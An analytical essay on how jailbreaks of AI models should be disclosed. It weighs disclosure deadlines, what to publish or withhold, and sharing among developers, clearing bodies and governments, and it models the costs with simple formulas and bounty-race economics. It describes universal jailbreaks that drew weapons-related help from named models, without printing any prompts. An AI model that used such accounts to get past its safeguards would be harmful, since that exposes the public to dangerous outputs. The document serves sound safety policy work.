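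The biology programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI require permanent silence, because their NDAs have no stated end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many jailbreakers post on X instead of accepting such terms. They also warn that people who lose faith in private channels may publish to get attention, retaliate or force a quick fix, citing a researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities. Insisting on permanent silence may therefore lead to more jailbreaks being published before the developer knows about them.

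### The deadlines finders set

Mindgard and HiddenLayer, two companies that look for weaknesses in AI systems, have published the rules they follow when they find flaws in others' products. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* has a section on AI, while HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* treats all flaws alike.

| | Mindgard | HiddenLayer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 90 days in the overview, 30 days in the detailed timeline | 60 days |
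| Extension | Usually up to 30 days, renewable if work continues | 30 days in special circumstances |
| Developer doesn't reply | Publishes after at least three attempts over 30 days or more | Publishes after 45 days if the developer hasn't acknowledged the report within 15 |
| Attackers are using the flaw | May notify people sooner or issue limited advice to defenders | May publish sooner, after reasonable efforts to contact the developer |
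| Developer needs to retrain the model | May extend the deadline if filters protect users in the meantime | No specific rule |

Mindgard's two deadlines contradict each other, so a developer can't tell whether it has one month or three. Mindgard's emergency rule refers to action before day 30, which suggests the shorter deadline applies. But if a developer never replies, Mindgard starts moving towards publication after about 30 days. If 30 days is also the normal deadline, a cooperative developer gets no more time than a silent one unless it earns an extension.

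HiddenLayer's 60 days start when it discovers a flaw or is told of one. If it takes two weeks to write its report, the developer has about six and a half weeks left. HiddenLayer asks people who find flaws in its own systems to give it more time, at least 90 days, before telling anyone else.

Mindgard grants extra time for retraining only to developers that have already put a filter in place. This suits jailbreaks well, because a developer can improve a filter much sooner than it can retrain a model. Mindgard also judges a fix by how well it works, and may keep a case open if simple rewording gets past the fix. It doesn't say how many rewordings it would try or how often they would have to succeed, so a developer could reasonably dispute the result.

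Both policies are less suitable for what Mindgard publishes. The company says it will include guidance on reproducing the flaw and enough technical detail to demonstrate it. This lets customers check whether a software bug affects them, but with a universal jailbreak that gets a model to explain chemical weapons, it could give every reader a working attack. If the developer had never replied, the model would probably still be vulnerable. Mindgard's executives have to approve each publication and could withhold details, but the policy doesn't require them to withhold any.

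HiddenLayer says that if a fix isn't likely in time, the product's maintainer must publish an advisory listing possible mitigations. HiddenLayer says it may then share details to help others protect themselves. This information helps a business that runs its own copy of a model and can add a filter, but not someone using a chatbot on the developer's website.

### What to publish and what to withhold

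A finder can publish some parts of a jailbreak report without the rest. The least sensitive part is usually the fact that the jailbreak exists. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in the system card for GPT-5.6, a document describing the model's safety tests, that the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Customers and governments learned from this that a determined expert could get past the safeguards, while most attackers probably assumed already that a search was likely to succeed.

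Naming the affected models makes a disclosure more useful to the public but also shows attackers which model to choose. Barton-Cooper published the results of testing 23 models from seven developers with 179 harmful requests. On the nine most vulnerable models, the jailbreak got a full answer to between 84% and 100% of the requests. Some of these models were still vulnerable when he published, but he decided that defenders and the public needed to know. The list could save an attacker a few hours of trying models one by one, while a business choosing a model can't practically run such a test itself.

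Knowing which models are affected can also change what a finding means. Resilient Cyber reports that when Amazon tested leading models, it found the behaviour it had reported in Fable 5 in all of them, including GPT-5.5 and Amazon's own. If this had been public when the government suspended Fable 5, people could have asked why officials were restricting only Anthropic's models.

The failure mechanism, the reason the technique works, is harder to handle. Developers of similar models need it to check their own safeguards, but an attacker could use it to rebuild the prompt. Barton-Cooper named the general types of technique he had used, because other people had already published each of them, but did not say how he combined them. He worried that even naming the types might be enough for someone to reconstruct the attack.

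How much such a list helps an attacker depends on the model. FAR.AI broke Gemini 3.1 Pro with little effort by combining public techniques, so listing the techniques saves an attacker little work on that model. On a model where the same kind of search found nothing, the right list could save most of the work. Finders should therefore say less about the mechanism when the model is hard to break, although other researchers most want to understand the jailbreaks that work on such models.

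Anyone with the full prompt can repeat the attack. Developers need it to reproduce the result, and researchers can use it to test defences, but ordinary readers gain almost nothing. Barton-Cooper gave the prompt to the affected developers he could reach, and lets AI safety institutes and other affected developers apply for the unredacted account.

Harmful outputs are different because they stay dangerous after the developer has fixed the model. If the bookshop chatbot reveals the alarm code, the owner can stop it from doing so again, but anyone who has read the code can still use it until the owner changes it. Correct instructions for making a nerve agent would keep working because nobody can change the chemistry. A finder can show how serious the outputs were without publishing them by asking a specialist to review them. Barton-Cooper had a biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation,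 read a sample from Gemini and Grok. The biologist judged that some instructions were incomplete or scientifically wrong, but that the models had given extensive, actionable detail on high-risk subjects.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) bases its rules for publishing test results on similar distinctions. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, tested eight models with downloadable weights, using 264 harmful requests and known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% when testers asked directly to 18.65% when they used the jailbreaks.

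MLCommons publishes each model's overall grade and how much worse the model does under attack. It also publishes results for each type of harm and each broad category of attack, but only averaged across the models. It withholds the exact prompts, the code that generates them and the names of the specific attacks, because attackers could use the material and developers could train their models on the prompts to get better scores without making the models safer. Some other benchmarks are more open. JailbreakBench, for example, requires people who submit results to release their attack prompts so that others can repeat the tests.

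MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible, so it considered the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. It asked how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether it could be reversed, and whether the information had a lawful use. It also asked what kind of people would act on the information, and whether attackers mainly lack knowledge or materials. Publishing a little more knowledge changes less if attackers already have the knowledge but can't get the materials.

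These questions can also lead to more disclosure. Material that sexually exploits children has no lawful use, yet child-safety experts told MLCommons that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons expects to publish them once it can give reliable margins of error, which it can't do yet because its automatic grader makes too many mistakes. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, it expects to keep publishing only averages across models.

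MLCommons keeps the prompts, answers, human judgements and scores, and lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine them under controlled conditions. This is a good answer to the objection that nobody can check a claim based on secret evidence. But the only review Maple and colleagues mention so far covered the attack code and was done by an MLCommons member organisation. A review by an auditor with no ties to MLCommons or the developers would be more convincing.

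A finder with one jailbreak could use the same arrangement and give an auditor the prompt, the outputs and a dated record of the tests. Maple and colleagues point out that dated submissions can also preserve credit for the researcher. Unlike MLCommons, the finder has no test to reuse, so one of the two reasons for permanent secrecy does not apply.

### What waiting costs

A simple formula shows when it helps to publish before a fix. Let *F* be the number of days from the report to the fix, and *T* the number of days from the report to publication. Let *h* be the average harm per day while the jailbreak is private, and *H* the harm per day while it is public but unfixed. The total loss is:

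**loss = h × min(F, T) + H × max(F − T, 0)**

The first part counts the days before publication or the fix, whichever comes first. The second counts any days when the jailbreak is public and still works. The numbers below are illustrative, with *h* = 1. Nobody has measured these harms for a real jailbreak.

| Case | F | T | H | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline, slow fix | 90 | After the fix | 20 | 90 |
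| 30-day deadline, met | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 30-day deadline, missed by 15 days | 45 | 30 | 20 | 330 |
| Same delay, with a 15-day extension | 45 | 45 | 20 | 45 |
| Same delay, no extension, prompt withheld | 45 | 30 | 3 | 75 |
| Immediate posting, fix in three days | 3 | 0 | 20 | 60 |

A deadline that makes the developer finish in 30 days instead of 90 prevents 60 units of harm. But each day the developer overruns adds 20 units, so an overrun of three days cancels the benefit. If the developer always either met the deadline or missed it by 15 days, it would have to meet it more than 80% of the time for the deadline to be better than none.

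An extension avoids most of this harm when a fix is nearly ready, which is why Mindgard and HiddenLayer allow extensions for developers that show progress. But if a finder always grants extensions, developers will soon notice that the deadline isn't real. Withholding the prompt also limits the harm. If publishing only the existence of the jailbreak raises the daily harm from 1 to 3, a fix that arrives 15 days after the deadline brings the total harm to 75, which is still less than the 90 from waiting for a slow fix.

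Immediate posting also does less harm than the slow private fix in this example, because the developer fixes the problem within three days. A hosted model could conceivably be fixed that quickly, as Sangfor's one-day updates suggest. But immediate posting risks other people's safety, since a fix that took five days would raise the harm to 100. If the finder had told the developer privately and given it the same three days, the harm would have been 3.

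The result changes if the fix is incomplete. Suppose the developer meets the 30-day deadline with a classifier that prevents 90% of the harm, and the finder then publishes the prompt. The remaining harm is 2 a day instead of 20. After another 30 days, the total harm reaches 90, the same as for a complete fix that took 90 days, and it keeps rising. If the finder had kept the prompt private, those 30 days would have added only 3. So a finder should test variants of the technique before publishing the prompt, rather than rely on the developer's word that the problem is fixed.

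If people have already downloaded a model, the fix may never reach some copies. The second part of the formula keeps growing as long as people use those copies, so no embargo is long enough to make publishing the prompt harmless. The finder can still reveal that the weakness exists, which lets businesses add their own filters or choose another model.

The formula treats the daily harm while the jailbreak is private as constant. In practice, it could be zero while nobody else knows the technique and rise as others find it. There are signs that it often isn't zero. Pliny independently developed a jailbreak similar to Barton-Cooper's, which worked on GPT-5.2. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes jailbreaks for Claude models being offered on the messaging service Telegram. It also reports that a Russian-speaking user of a criminal forum claimed to have bypassed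 Fable 5's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) one day after the model's release. ZeroFox sells security services and the forum user may have been boasting, but at least some criminals are looking for jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI systems for help with weapons and planning attacks. This weakens the argument that keeping a jailbreak private makes it safe, but not the case for withholding prompts, because a group that has to train its members to find jailbreaks would save time if it could copy one.

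### Whether deadlines make developers faster

Under the formula, a deadline is better only if it speeds up the fix. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, an economics paper by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu (2008), models a vendor that chooses when to release a patch and a public authority that chooses when to disclose the flaw. The vendor bears only part of the harm to its customers, so it patches later than would be best for society. The authority can make the vendor patch sooner by shortening the period of secrecy.

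In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Telang and two colleagues studied real patches using data from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 2% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, that chance would rise to about 5% once the flaw was public, and the average wait would fall from 50 days to 20.

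This is good evidence that publicity makes software vendors work faster, but it doesn't justify publishing every flaw immediately. If the fix arrives two and a half times as fast, immediate publication reduces the total harm only when a public flaw does less than two and a half times as much daily harm as a private one. With the illustrative figure of 20 times, immediate publication would cause 400 units of harm on average (20 days at 20 a day), compared with 50 for secrecy (50 days at 1 a day). With a deadline, the threat of publication may hurry the developer before attackers learn anything. But the 2010 study mainly measured what happened after disclosure, so the effect of the threat alone could be larger or smaller.

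The reason vendors hurry probably applies to AI developers too. Other people bear most of the harm from a jailbreak, but the developer suffers when customers and officials read about it. Anthropic had a new classifier within weeks of the Fable 5 suspension, whereas some developers that Barton-Cooper told privately hadn't fixed his jailbreak after many months. These are only two cases, and losing access to its newest models put far more pressure on Anthropic than a blog post would have. The factor of two and a half is less likely to apply to AI developers. It comes from software companies writing patches years ago, and a developer that can retrain a classifier in days has less time to save.

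Deadlines also don't give developers more staff. Sistany cites figures from Qualys, a security company, on software flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. The number of cases that organisations had to deal with grew by 78%. The median time to close one stayed at nine days, but the share left completely untouched rose from 12% to 16%. These organisations were installing patches rather than writing them, but a developer that receives hundreds of jailbreak reports could have the same problem. If every finder sets a 30-day deadline, staff may work on whichever report has the nearest deadline instead of the most dangerous one. Finders could avoid this by setting short deadlines only for serious jailbreaks, but they and developers would first have to agree on a severity scale.

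### Whether secrecy protects users

Developers keep many details of their safeguards secret because they could help attackers. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, test this reasoning with a mathematical model. It contains honest hackers, who report the flaws they find, and malicious ones, who exploit or sell them. Each hacker chooses which system to examine, if any. Examining an open system costs nothing, while examining a closed one has a cost, such as the effort of working out how it functions or the risk of a lawsuit. The first person to find a flaw wins a reward, and a more skilled hacker is more likely to be first. If hacker *i* has skill *sᵢ*, and *w* is a function that rises with skill, the chance of winning is:

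**w(sᵢ) ÷ the sum of w(s) for everyone examining the same system**

Suppose two equally skilled hackers, one honest and one malicious, can each examine an open system or a closed one, and that examining the closed one costs 10. A flaw in either system would earn the honest hacker 8 and the malicious one 100. The honest hacker won't pay 10 to earn 8, and so examines the open system. The malicious hacker could compete there for an even chance of 100, worth 50 on average, but would make 90 after costs by examining the closed system without competition. The malicious hacker therefore finds the flaw in the closed system, leaving the honest one to find the flaw in the open system.

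Park and Park prove that the same pattern holds with many hackers and many systems. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing targets, an honest person is more likely to be the first to find the flaws in an open system than in a closed one. The effort of examining a closed system deters people who expect small rewards, and most of those people are honest.

The result depends on several assumptions. Malicious hackers must generally gain more from a flaw than honest ones do, which Park and Park support with interviews in which honest hackers described turning down large sums. Skill must be distributed the same way in both groups. There must also be enough hackers, though the number needn't be huge. If five people on average examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7%. At least a few honest hackers must also be able to examine an open system without giving anything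 up. The proof doesn't automatically work if everybody has to give up even a little, although Park and Park believe that open systems would still be safer in practice.

Some of this fits jailbreaks well. Anyone can type prompts into a chatbot, but honest finders have more to lose from a ban or a lawsuit than criminals with disposable accounts. Terms that forbid testing therefore deter the people a developer would most like to hear from. Some honest finders also need almost no effort to find a jailbreak, because they come across it while doing something else, as Barton-Cooper did with his training data.

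Other assumptions in the model fit jailbreaks less well. It assumes that the contest for a system ends when somebody finds a flaw, and that an honest winner gets the flaw fixed. Park and Park suggest treating a longer search as a series of contests. But a language model may have hundreds of jailbreaks, so an honest finder who discovers one hasn't necessarily stopped an attacker from finding another. And reporting a jailbreak protects nobody if the developer ignores the report.

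The model also compares systems that are easy to examine with ones that are hard to examine. It doesn't compare publishing a working prompt with keeping it private, so it supports letting outsiders test safeguards and telling them how the system works, but it doesn't support releasing attacks that still succeed. A developer can invite anyone to test its AI system, publish the design of its safeguards, and still ask finders to withhold a prompt until it has a fix.

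Keeping unfixed jailbreaks secret is also risky. Sistany argues that a list of confirmed but unfixed software flaws is worth more to an attacker than the source code, because someone has already found and tested them. A developer's collection of jailbreak reports is a similar target, since it contains prompts that work and perhaps the dangerous answers they produced. The longer the developer leaves those jailbreaks unfixed, the more an attacker gains by stealing the collection. A finder who has signed a permanent NDA can't press the developer to fix them sooner by threatening to publish.

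## Sharing a report among several developers and with governments

A finder whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has to decide how many of the companies to tell. If the finder tells only one, that company may fix its own model while the others stay exposed. Telling all of them means more people know the technique and may leak it. The first company to announce a fix may also alert attackers, who can then look for the same weakness in the other companies' models.

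Longpre and Appel write that many researchers either don't report a flaw or tell just one AI developer, although the same flaw often affects similar systems. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass these reports on to competitors. Anyone who wants to alert every affected company usually has to fill in a separate form for each, repeating much of the same information.

### Three developers and one publication date

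Suppose a jailbreak works on models from three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, which need 5, 20 and 60 days to fix it. As in the example with one developer, the jailbreak does 1 unit of harm a day on each unfixed model while the prompt is private, and 20 once it is public. Each developer installs its fix as soon as it is ready, and the finder chooses a single date to publish the prompt.

| Prompt published on | Harm through Ash's model | Birch's | Cedar's | Total |
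|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100 | 400 | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| Day 5 | 5 | 305 | 1,105 | 1,415 |
| Day 20 | 5 | 20 | 820 | 845 |
| Day 30 | 5 | 20 | 630 | 655 |
| Day 60 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 85 |

Publishing as soon as Ash is ready does nearly as much harm as publishing at once. Waiting for Cedar does the least, but gives Cedar no reason to hurry. If the finder sets day 20 as the deadline and Cedar meets it, total harm falls to 45. But each day Cedar overruns adds 20, so the deadline does more harm than waiting if Cedar finishes after day 22.

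If Cedar stops replying, the finder could announce on day 20 that the jailbreak exists and withhold the prompt. If that raises the daily harm to 3 instead of 20, the total harm is 165, about twice the harm of waiting for Cedar but a fifth of the harm of publishing the prompt that day.

If Ash and Birch held back their fixes until day 60 so that nobody noticed a change, all three models would stay exposed for 60 days and the harm would rise to 180. With ordinary software, attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what a patch repaired. They learn less from a new filter on a hosted model, because they can't see the filter and would notice a change only if they had already tried something similar. Ash should therefore normally install its fix at once and delay the announcement. Releasing a new version of a downloadable model may reveal more, because attackers can examine it.

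Ash could also help the others. If it shared the examples it used to train its classifier on day 5, and Birch and Cedar each needed ten more days to use them, the total would fall to 35. For this reason, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to share data and fixes routinely.

Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with three recipients and 18% with ten. But telling only Ash would leave the other two models exposed, and the total harm would reach 735 after a year. Even if a leak came on the first day, telling all three would do more harm over that year only if the leak were more than 40% likely. This comparison assumes that Ash never leaks and that Birch and Cedar never discover the problem on their own.

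Embargoed details sometimes leak. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 69% of websites. IT Brew's *Massive PHP flaw highlights cybersecurity challenges in the AI era* reports that details leaked before the coordinated disclosure, and that one security team heard about the flaw the afternoon before it.

Attackers may also find a flaw on their own during a long embargo. *The End of Long Embargoes*, from the newsletter inbitcoinwetrust, says attackers found a flaw in payment software within days of it being reported privately and used it to steal money. In the same month as the PHP leak, the developers of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, ended long embargoes for flaws that AI models can easily find. The newsletter's account is dramatic, and one theft doesn't show how often this happens. Still, the case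 for waiting 60 days for Cedar is weaker if the jailbreak is easy to rediscover.

### How one report reaches many recipients

In software, a finder can ask CERT/CC to coordinate the disclosure. The finder fills in a form, stating among other things whether the flaw is public or soon will be. CERT/CC then contacts the affected vendors, helps them agree on fixes and an embargo, and publishes an advisory afterwards.

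The difficult step in sharing a jailbreak report is working out whom to contact. The coordinator would have to try the prompt several times on every model likely to be affected, because the results vary by chance. Those tests could break the developers' terms of use if done without permission.

When several companies are involved, the coordinator also has to keep track of them. Longpre and colleagues point to Vultron, a protocol published by Allen Householder in 2022, which models multi-party disclosure as a set of states that change as people act. On day 10 of the example, Ash has installed a fix, Birch and Cedar are still working on theirs, the embargo is in force, and the public doesn't know. If somebody leaks the prompt that day, the embargo ends for everyone, but Birch and Cedar are no closer to a fix. Although a shared model doesn't speed up the fixes, it helps the participants agree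 on where a case stands and what should happen next.

FLARE-AI, the reporting tool built by Longpre and colleagues, is for finders who don't know where to send a report. Its form has eight steps and begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers about harm and intent determine the type of report. For example, a jailbreak that nobody has yet misused would be filed as a vulnerability report.

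The finder then names the affected models and can add contact details. The form leaves out questions that don't apply to that type of report and links to the usage policies for those models. Six fields are required, but a thorough report can fill as many as 30, including how to reproduce the flaw and when the finder plans to publish.

At the last step, FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. One version uses JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information and links it to a shared definition, so that software can match reports about the same model across databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the models and the type of flaw. The finder chooses among dozens of developers, government agencies, databases and coordinators, and the tool sends the report by email or directly to their systems. It can also convert the report into CERT/CC's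 format. By default it stores nothing, and finders who prefer to send the report themselves can download it.

This saves the finder a lot of typing, but they still have to know which models are affected. Someone who tested only Ash's and Birch's models might not think to send the report to Cedar. What each recipient gets also matters, because sending a working prompt to a public incident database could amount to publishing it. In Longpre and colleagues' design, developers receive the full technical details, while incident databases receive only public information.

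Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but none worked for xAI. Security researchers tried prototypes of the reporting system by submitting real flaws they had found earlier. Their difficulties led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model. They also warned that many reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system.

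These sessions tested whether people could use the form, not whether it gets jailbreaks fixed sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave the form's effect on reporting rates and coordination to future research. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to the tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing soon after its release in July 2026, call it early-stage and note that it depends on developers choosing to engage. Neither account gives figures for the tool's use since launch.

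### What developers share with each other

A developer that receives a jailbreak report can also warn its competitors. In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The agreement covers jailbreaks and other weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the six companies in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

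Companies may use what they receive for safety and security only. They can use a competitor's jailbreak to improve their own safeguards, test their models, or generate training examples that address a known gap. In the example, Birch and Cedar could benefit from Ash's work in these ways.

The agreement could also help jailbreak reports reach other developers when an NDA might prevent the finder from sharing them. A finder in Anthropic's biology programme, for example, has no clear right to tell OpenAI about a jailbreak, but Anthropic's terms let the company share the finder's submission, and the Forum gives it a way to do so. The finder wouldn't necessarily know whether Anthropic had shared it.

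The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and that this has supported their safety work. It doesn't give the number of jailbreaks, how quickly companies shared them, or how many led to a fix. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* says the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how the Forum would enforce it, if at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public reporting on how much the agreement is used. Outsiders could judge whether the agreement matters from totals of shared jailbreaks by month and severity, which wouldn't reveal any prompts.

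The pilot also leaves out some developers whose models are easy to jailbreak, notably xAI. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies. Until it does, a member that learns of a jailbreak affecting Grok has to contact xAI outside the pilot.

### Proposals for a central clearing body

In 2025, Longpre and Appel proposed a centre that would send reports to a model's original developer, companies that build products on the model, and services that host downloadable copies. The centre would set the disclosure period for sensitive flaws, help with requests for more time, and eventually inform the public.

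Barton-Cooper and Gleave's 2026 proposal covers only jailbreaks but gives the organisation more to do. Besides grading reports and publishing statistics on them, it would accept submissions all year from people whose identities it had checked. It would tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and could host shared data for training classifiers. Afterwards, it would help finders publish and get credit, and pay them from a fund supported by the developers.

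**Funding.** A body funded by developers would depend on the companies it grades, and a developer unhappy with its grades could threaten to leave. Fixing contributions for several years would make this harder. The body would also have to decide whether to warn developers that don't pay. Members would be subsidising their competitors if it did, but withholding warnings would harm people who had no part in the decision. In the example, leaving Cedar's model unfixed for a year would do 365 units of harm, compared with 60 if Cedar received the report. The body should therefore warn every developer and restrict other benefits, such as shared training data, to members. Public funding would avoid these problems but could expose the body to political pressure, which matters if the government is in a dispute with a developer.

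A central collection of unfixed jailbreaks would be a bigger target than any one developer's, a risk that Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. FLARE-AI largely avoids this risk by not keeping copies, but an organisation that grades reports has to see the prompts and answers, and one that hosts training data has to keep some of them. Such an organisation could delete harmful answers once specialists had graded them, and store prompts separately from the names of the models they work on. The Forum's members already exchange jailbreak collections, so one well-protected store might be safer than copies at six companies, but only if it replaced some of those copies.

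**Competition law.** Competitors that exchange information risk breaking competition law if they use it to coordinate their business. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members' experts and lawyers spent a year defining what they could share, and the limits on permitted uses are partly a response to this risk. An independent body could simplify matters because developers would deal with it instead of with each other. But if the developers jointly decided what to pay for a jailbreak, they could look like buyers fixing a price, so the body should set its own rewards. It should also keep agreements on when to publish a jailbreak separate from decisions about when to release a product.

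Another obstacle is developers' fear that records could help someone sue them for negligence. A plaintiff generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. It would help to show that the company received a report that its model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, then did nothing for six months. A company that never read the report could try to claim that it didn't know, so developers have a reason to avoid an organisation that keeps dated records.

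But this works only if the developer controls the record. If a clearing body can prove that it delivered the report in March, a developer that ignored the report faces the same evidence against it and can't show that it fixed the problem. Fixing the problem quickly then becomes its best defence. Liability gives a developer more reason to keep quiet about jailbreaks that its own staff discover, because outsiders may never learn about them.

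The Forum therefore warns against sharing arrangements that automatically trigger duties to report to regulators, since companies would share less. Lawmakers could stop courts from treating a shared report as an admission of fault, while still letting them ask what the company did after receiving it. Broader protection would weaken the pressure on companies to fix the problems reported to them. Developers disagree about how far legal protection should go. OpenAI initially supported SB 3444, the bill to limit liability for mass harm, while Anthropic opposed it from the start and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

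### What governments receive

A government can't usually fix a company's model, but it can warn likely targets, test whether other models have the same weakness, or restrict access. The Fable 5 suspension gave developers a reason to fear such restrictions. On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. Anthropic will also give officials its misuse reports before publishing them.

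Anthropic promised to act quickly but didn't set a deadline or define "significant". Its severity scale could supply a threshold for cyberattacks but not for biology. Anthropic should also say in each notification whether weaker models can do the same thing, or when it expects to know.

Anthropic also promised to take part in a new government clearinghouse. President Trump ordered its creation on June 2, 2026, in section 2(d) of the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The section directs the Treasury to work with other agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and check software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily.

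The section doesn't mention jailbreaks. If someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find a flaw in a hospital's software, the clearinghouse clearly covers the flaw, but not necessarily the jailbreak. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen has no obvious place in the clearinghouse.

The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle. It declined to name the companies involved, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. An official said the aim was to avoid scanning for or fixing the same vulnerabilities twice. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that the administration hadn't specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Those details matter to anyone considering sending it a working jailbreak.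 Experts quoted by Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Legal protection for companies that share information with Gold Eagle may also be temporary. When Gold Eagle launched, National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* noted that the main protections, under a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, were authorised only until September 30, 2026.

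The UK's AI Security Institute tests models itself, so it doesn't have to wait for reports. But the public learned about the jailbreaks it found in GPT-5.6 from OpenAI's system card, and a developer can influence the wording and prominence of findings published in its own document. If the institute published a short statement on every model it tests, readers could compare it with the developer's account.

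Existing laws mostly require reports after harm has occurred. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires leading developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines largely by actual injury or catastrophic harm. A developer might have to report an attack carried out with a jailbreak, but wouldn't normally have to report a finder's demonstration that such an attack was possible.

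The Forum prefers to leave warnings of this kind to voluntary sharing, because a broad legal duty could overwhelm regulators with minor reports. That is a good reason not to require a report for every jailbreak. But a universal jailbreak that gives expert help with biological weapons is most worth reporting before anyone uses it. A duty based on a jailbreak's severity, rather than on harm already done, would cover it, though developers could avoid reporting by understating the severity unless someone independent checked their ratings.

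## Competition among finders to be first

Finders of jailbreaks compete for rewards, for public credit, and against attackers. Suppose a bookshop owner offers a prize to the first customer who gets the alarm code out of the shop's chatbot. Some customers want the money, so they race to submit a prompt that works. Others would rather be known as the person who broke the chatbot, so they try to post a screenshot first. A burglar also wants the code, and won't tell anyone about finding it. These races can conflict, because a finder who posts a jailbreak on the day of a model's release may win the credit but probably gives up any bounty and may help attackers.

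### The race for a reward

In OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contest, only the first finder to reach the target could collect the full $25,000. The value of such a prize to a participant depends on how many other people are trying. Suppose *n* people search and each succeeds with chance *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer then pays *V* to whichever successful finder submitted first. If everybody is equally likely to be the fastest, each person can expect an equal share of that payment:

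**expected reward = V × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) ÷ n**

With *V* = $25,000 and *p* = 0.1, this gives:

| People searching | Chance that somebody succeeds | Expected reward for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $2,500 |
| 10 | 65% | $1,628 |
| 22 | 90% | $1,024 |
| 50 | 99% | $497 |

Suppose each search costs $1,000 in time and computing. People keep joining until there are 22 of them, because a 23rd would lower each person's expected reward to $991, less than the cost of searching. Together, the 22 finders spend $22,000 competing for an expected payment of about $22,500, which leaves them a total expected profit of only about $500. If the developer raises the prize to $50,000, 49 people join, and each still expects to receive only about $1,000.

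Whether the developer wants 22 people searching depends on how much a discovery is worth. The 22nd person raises the chance of a discovery by only 1.1 percentage points. If a discovery is worth $25,000, that person's search adds $274 of value for $1,000 of effort, and the best number of searchers is nine. But a universal jailbreak for biological weapons could do far more than $25,000 of harm if nobody reported it. The 22nd search is worth its cost if a discovery is worth more than about $91,000.

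The formula simplifies the competition in several ways. Finders differ in skill, and people who expect to lose may stay away. Finders also choose how hard to work, which the formula treats as fixed. Their chances aren't independent, because many of them start with the same public techniques and fail for the same reasons. Some care about recognition as well as money. OpenAI and Anthropic choose who takes part in their biology programmes, so entry isn't open to everyone. The formula also covers only one prize, whereas Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, so finders there lose out only to someone who has already reported the same one.

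### Adding attackers to the race

*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a bounty programme in which finders compete with attackers and everybody chooses how hard to search. A software company first sets its release date and bounties. Then *n* expert finders and *m* attackers look for a severe flaw, and only the first to find it gains anything. A finder receives the bounty *B* and recognition worth *r*, while an attacker makes *W* from exploiting the flaw. Less skilled finders look for minor flaws, which attackers ignore.

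The cost of effort rises with its square, so working twice as hard costs four times as much. If everybody works equally hard, each person's chance of being first is 1 ÷ (*n* + *m*). Someone who works harder than the average of the others has a better chance. Let *K* be the chance that a severe flaw remains after release, and let *c* measure how costly effort is, which for simplicity is the same here for both sides. Each person stops where a little more effort would cost as much as it adds to their expected gain:

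**finder's effort = K × (B + r) ÷ (c × (n + m))**

**attacker's effort = K × W ÷ (c × (n + m))**

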